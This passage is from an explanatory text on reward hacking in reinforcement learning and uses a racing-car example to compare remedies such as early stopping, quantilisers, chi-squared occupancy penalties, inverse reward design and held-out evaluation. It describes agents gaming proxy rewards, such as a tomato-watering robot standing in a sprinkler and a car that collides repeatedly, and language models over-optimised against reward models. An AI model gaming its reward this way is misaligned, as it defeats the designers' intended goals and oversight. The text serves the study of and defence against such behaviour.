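Here $R_1$ is the proxy, $M$ removes any part of it that can't affect the ranking of policies, and $\lVert M R_1 \rVert$ is the fastest possible gain. When the gain per unit drops below the threshold, at least one goal within the angle $\theta$ would get worse if the search continued.

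The earlier example with distance and clean driving shows the rule's strengths and weaknesses. In that example, the search reached the edge of the achievable region and then moved along it.

| Weight on clean driving | Bound $\theta$ | Stop when gain falls below | Gain along the edge | Goal with the rule | Goal without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 34° (correct) | 0.57 | 0.13 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 5° (too small) | 0.09 | 0.13 | 8 | 8 |
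| 0.4 | 23° (correct) | 0.42 | 0.06 | 10.6 | 12 |

In the first row, the rule stops the search at the edge and saves 2 points. In the second, the designer trusts the proxy too much, so the rule never triggers. In the third, the rule stops a search that would have found the best possible driver, because the proxy alone isn't enough to distinguish that case from a harmful one.

When Karwowski and colleagues applied the rule to all their small tasks, it removed every fall in the intended goal. It also reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the type and size of the task, with smaller losses when the proxy was close to the goal. Only 19.3% of the original runs had any fall to prevent, so in most runs the rule reduced the reward without any benefit. The researchers recommend it for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

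The method is also hard to apply outside small tasks. The program has to estimate how often the policy takes each action in each state, which can take a lot of computation and give noisy results. The designer also needs a value for the bound $\theta$, perhaps from experts who judge a sample of behaviour. Those experts could instead judge the policy at intervals and stop the training when the policy gets worse.

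The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists several ways to restrain optimisation, including early-stopping indicators, stronger penalties for moving away from the original model, and changes to the reward's shape, such as bounds. It says that in language-model training, aggressive optimisation against an imperfect proxy inevitably harms true quality once the policy has moved far enough. This fairly describes the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, but it overstates the theory, because quality can keep rising when the proxy's errors are independent and light-tailed.

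### Choosing at random among good candidates

A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits selection instead of training time. It ranks candidates from a trusted source by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. This makes any candidate at most $1/q$ times as likely to be picked as it would be by sampling directly from the source. If candidates from the source cause an average harm of $c$, the quantiliser's picks cause an average harm of at most $c/q$, whatever is wrong with the proxy.

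In the earlier example, a rare bug made the top scorer among 10,000 drivers no better than one picked at random. With $q = 1\%$, the designer picks at random from the top 100, about 90 of whom got there by driving well, so the average quality of the chosen driver is about 2.4. With $q = 0.1\%$, the designer picks from the top ten, nearly all of whom owe their scores to the bug, and the benefit disappears.

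A quantiliser gives up the best driver. If there were no bug, picking the highest score would give an average quality of about 3.9. The designer also needs to know roughly how rare the serious errors are to set $q$. The guarantee depends on the trusted source, because if it supplies a thousand mediocre drivers who all scrape the walls, the quantiliser will too.

### Staying close to a trusted driver

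Designers of language models already penalize a policy for moving far from the original model. Laidlaw and colleagues ask how large that penalty should be and what it should measure. They first explain why a designer would choose a proxy such as average speed. It looks reasonable because, among ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. They call a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the situations and actions of some base policy, such as ordinary human driving.

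From that correlation they prove a lower bound on the true improvement. If $G$ is the gain in the proxy over the base policy and $T$ is the gain in the true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy, then

$$T \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

$\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from that of the base policy. Suppose $r = 0.8$ and the proxy has risen by 2 standard deviations. If $\chi^2 = 4$, the true reward has risen by at least 1 standard deviation. If $\chi^2 = 25$, the bound is −1.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen. A designer can apply the bound by maximising the proxy return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$. The penalty should therefore be stronger when the proxy is less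 correlated with the true reward.

This differs in two ways from the usual penalty, which applies KL divergence to the policy's choice of action at each step. KL divergence can stay small even when a policy makes rare extremes far more likely. In the earlier example with a heavy-tailed reward, a policy could gain a great deal from one run in 100,000 with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. The $\chi^2$ divergence of the same policy is about 100 million, because it squares the new probability before dividing by the old one.

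The usual penalty can also miss the cumulative effect of small changes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the base policy but left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a car that steers slightly wide at every step would end up on the grass. Penalising changes in occupancy detects such drift because it compares where the two policies end up as well as what they do there.

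Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in five settings, including three simulators that Pan and colleagues had used. In the diabetes simulator they reversed the earlier roles, making the patient's health the true reward and using a proxy that emphasised cost. The other two settings were a language model and a small game in which a robot waters tomatoes but can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, because every plant looks watered from there. The table gives the true reward, and higher is better.

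| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Usual penalty | Occupancy penalty ($\chi^2$) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

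In every setting, optimising the proxy alone did much worse than the base policy, while optimising it with the new penalty did better. The penalised policy achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and diabetes, but only 11% in the pandemic. For the language model, the occupancy and action penalties are the same, so only the change from KL to $\chi^2$ had an effect, which was small. In the tomato game, the agent trained on the true reward scored lower than the penalised one, so its training can't have found the best policy.

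The figures are somewhat too favorable to all the penalties, because the researchers used the true reward to find the best strength for each one. A designer without access to the true reward would have to guess. The new penalty worked across a wider range of strengths, so a bad guess would do less harm. It is harder to implement, though, because the program has to train a second network to estimate how the occupancy has changed.

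For racing, the main drawback is that the base driver limits what the car can learn. The bound applies only if the new policy does only things that the base policy might also do. A cautious base driver would keep the car off the walls but might also keep it from finding a faster line. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* builds on this framework by optimising against a set of possible correlated rewards.

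### Reading the score as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted, whereas the remedies so far maximise that function with care. A designer writes a reward function with certain conditions in mind, so it is much better evidence of what they wanted in those conditions than in others.

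"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt, grass and targets. Later the robot meets lava, which she never thought about and her reward function doesn't penalise, so a robot that optimises that function as written will drive straight through the lava.

The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* asks instead which true rewards would have led Alice to write this function. It assumes that she probably chose a function that produces good behaviour on her test maps:

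$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*} \cdot \tilde{\phi}\right).$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ stands for the weights she wrote and $w^*$ for the weights she intended. The list $\tilde{\phi}$ gives how often the robot would cross each kind of terrain on the test maps if it followed $\tilde{w}$, and $\beta$ is how good a designer the robot assumes she is. Since the test maps have no lava, the lava entry in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero, and the true weight on lava has no effect on the probability. The robot therefore keeps all its initial uncertainty about that weight.

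The robot then plans for the worst case. Suppose a short route takes 6 steps, 2 of them over lava, and a detour takes 10. The robot loses 1 point for each step and considers three possible values for a step on lava.

| Extra points per step on lava | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −46 | −10 |
| 0 (as written) | −6 | −10 |
| +5 | +4 | −10 |
| Worst case | −46 | −10 |

The robot takes the detour. The same reasoning protects it when two measurements that always agreed in testing later disagree. In another version, one sensor registered certain new cells as the target and the other registered them as grass. The robot went to a cell that both registered as the target.

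Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often a robot touched lava on maps that were 5% lava. With their method, the robot reliably avoided lava when it could tell the terrain types apart. The method still helped when the robot had only 50 raw numbers for each cell and no category for lava. It did worse when the designer's function relied on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, because the classifier labelled some lava as target and the robot then couldn't detect that it was unfamiliar.

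The researchers acknowledge that planning for the worst has drawbacks. The robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold. The worst case also depends on what counts as zero reward, so they had to choose a reference point. The method has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which is slow in complex environments. It also assumes that a weighted sum of the available features can express the true reward.

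For a race designer, a more important assumption is that the score is reliable in the conditions where the designer tested it. If the designer wrote the score for dry tracks, the car would be cautious around standing water. But driver B hit six things on the track the designer had in mind, so the method would infer that the designer probably approved of the collisions.

Later work has tried to get more information from the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extends the method to ask the designer follow-up questions, as the original researchers had hoped. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then combines them into one estimate of the true reward. Its user study compared this approach with writing a single reward for all the environments.

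*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method for choosing which environment to show the designer next. In tests with a simulated designer, choosing environments for what they would reveal produced better rewards than choosing them at random or picking those that looked difficult. In one useful case, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, which most people would consider easy. Real designers are less consistent than simulated ones, so it is uncertain how large the benefit would be in practice. Including easy-looking cases in tests takes little effort.

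### Designing the score more carefully

When Knox and colleagues reported how common trial and error was among designers of driving rewards, they knew of no research on how it affects the result. Some of them later helped study this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* by Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023).

Booth and colleagues found that a designer can fit a reward function so closely to one learning algorithm and its settings that it is no longer the best choice for another algorithm. They saw this in computer experiments and then when they watched experts design rewards. The experts also tended to judge how good each step was, while the algorithm maximises the sum over all steps. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for each second on the track and 10 points for finishing a lap, because staying on the track is good and finishing is better. A 100-second lap then earns 110 points,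 more than the 70 points for a 60-second lap.

Both mistakes have simple remedies. A designer can add up the score for whole drives before training, and can try a promising score with a second algorithm and a longer training time before settling on it. The second remedy multiplies the computing needed, which is probably why few designers use it.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a numerical measure of how well a reward function's ranking of different patterns of behaviour agrees with a person's ranking, the same kind of comparison that Knox and colleagues make by hand. The paper warns that the result will mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites Booth and colleagues alongside newer methods in which language models propose reward functions. These methods can try many more candidates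 than a person can, which increases the danger that Booth and colleagues describe, because each extra candidate is another chance to find a function that merely suits the tests.

### Measures kept out of training

The most direct defence is to measure something that the training never uses. For the racing car, this could be its finishing position against new drivers on new tracks. If raced distance keeps rising while results in those races get worse, the designer has found a Goodhart effect, even without knowing its cause. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says that a high score from a reward model isn't enough for a language model, and that the finished system needs fresh human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

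Such a measure stays independent only as long as nobody uses it to choose between designs. A designer who tries 50 versions of the score and keeps the one whose driver wins the most test races is optimising for those races, and some of the winner's success will be luck. A second set of races, run once at the end, gives a result that this selection hasn't inflated. In the threshold search by Moskovitz and colleagues, the evaluation score was no longer an independent measure because the program adjusted the thresholds to raise it. Held-out measures can also share a bias with the training signal, as probably happened in OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update.

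Logging each term separately takes even less effort. When the search replaces driver A with driver B, the total rises, but a log with one line per term shows that collisions have risen too. Moskovitz and colleagues likewise point out that when a language model's rewards are added together, a change in the total can't be attributed to any one of them. The log should use the original units, because normalised terms can hide how bad the driving is. It covers only what the designer measures, but that can include quantities that have no weight in the score, such as engine wear or contact with other cars.

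### Back to the racing score

The remedies catch different faults, so the choice depends on what the designer fears most.

| Remedy | Racing fault it would catch | Racing fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on collisions and time off the track | Driver B's six collisions | Engine wear, if nothing measures it |
| Ranking or soft minimum | A reckless driver with a high total | A wrong measurement within a term |
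| Early stopping | Clean driving that declines late in training | A loophole that pays from the start, such as circling |
| Quantiliser | A rare bug that adds metres | A habit that most trusted drivers share |
| Penalty for leaving a base driver | Sliding along walls, if the base driver never does | The base driver's own faults |
| Inverse reward design | Confident driving through standing water | Driver B, who crashed in familiar conditions |
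| A second algorithm and longer training | Weights that suited only the first set-up | A term that nobody thought to include |
| Held-out races | Fast laps alone but poor results in traffic | Harm that the race results don't reflect |
| Separate logs | Driver B's collisions, as soon as they begin | Anything the designer doesn't record |

For the example score, a designer could add a log and a limit in an afternoon, and these would deal with driver B with almost no downside. The next step would be held-out races against other cars, which can reveal faults that nobody predicted. The methods backed by theorems are harder to apply because they require a bound on the proxy's error, a trusted driver or a measured correlation. They make most sense where a bad controller could do damage before anyone noticed, which is rarely the case in a simulator.

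None of the remedies in the table helps a car that never learns to complete a lap, because the search has failed and the score may be fine. Some remedies can make that problem worse. A strict collision limit, like a large penalty, can keep a car early in training on the start line, so the designer should tighten the limit in stages.
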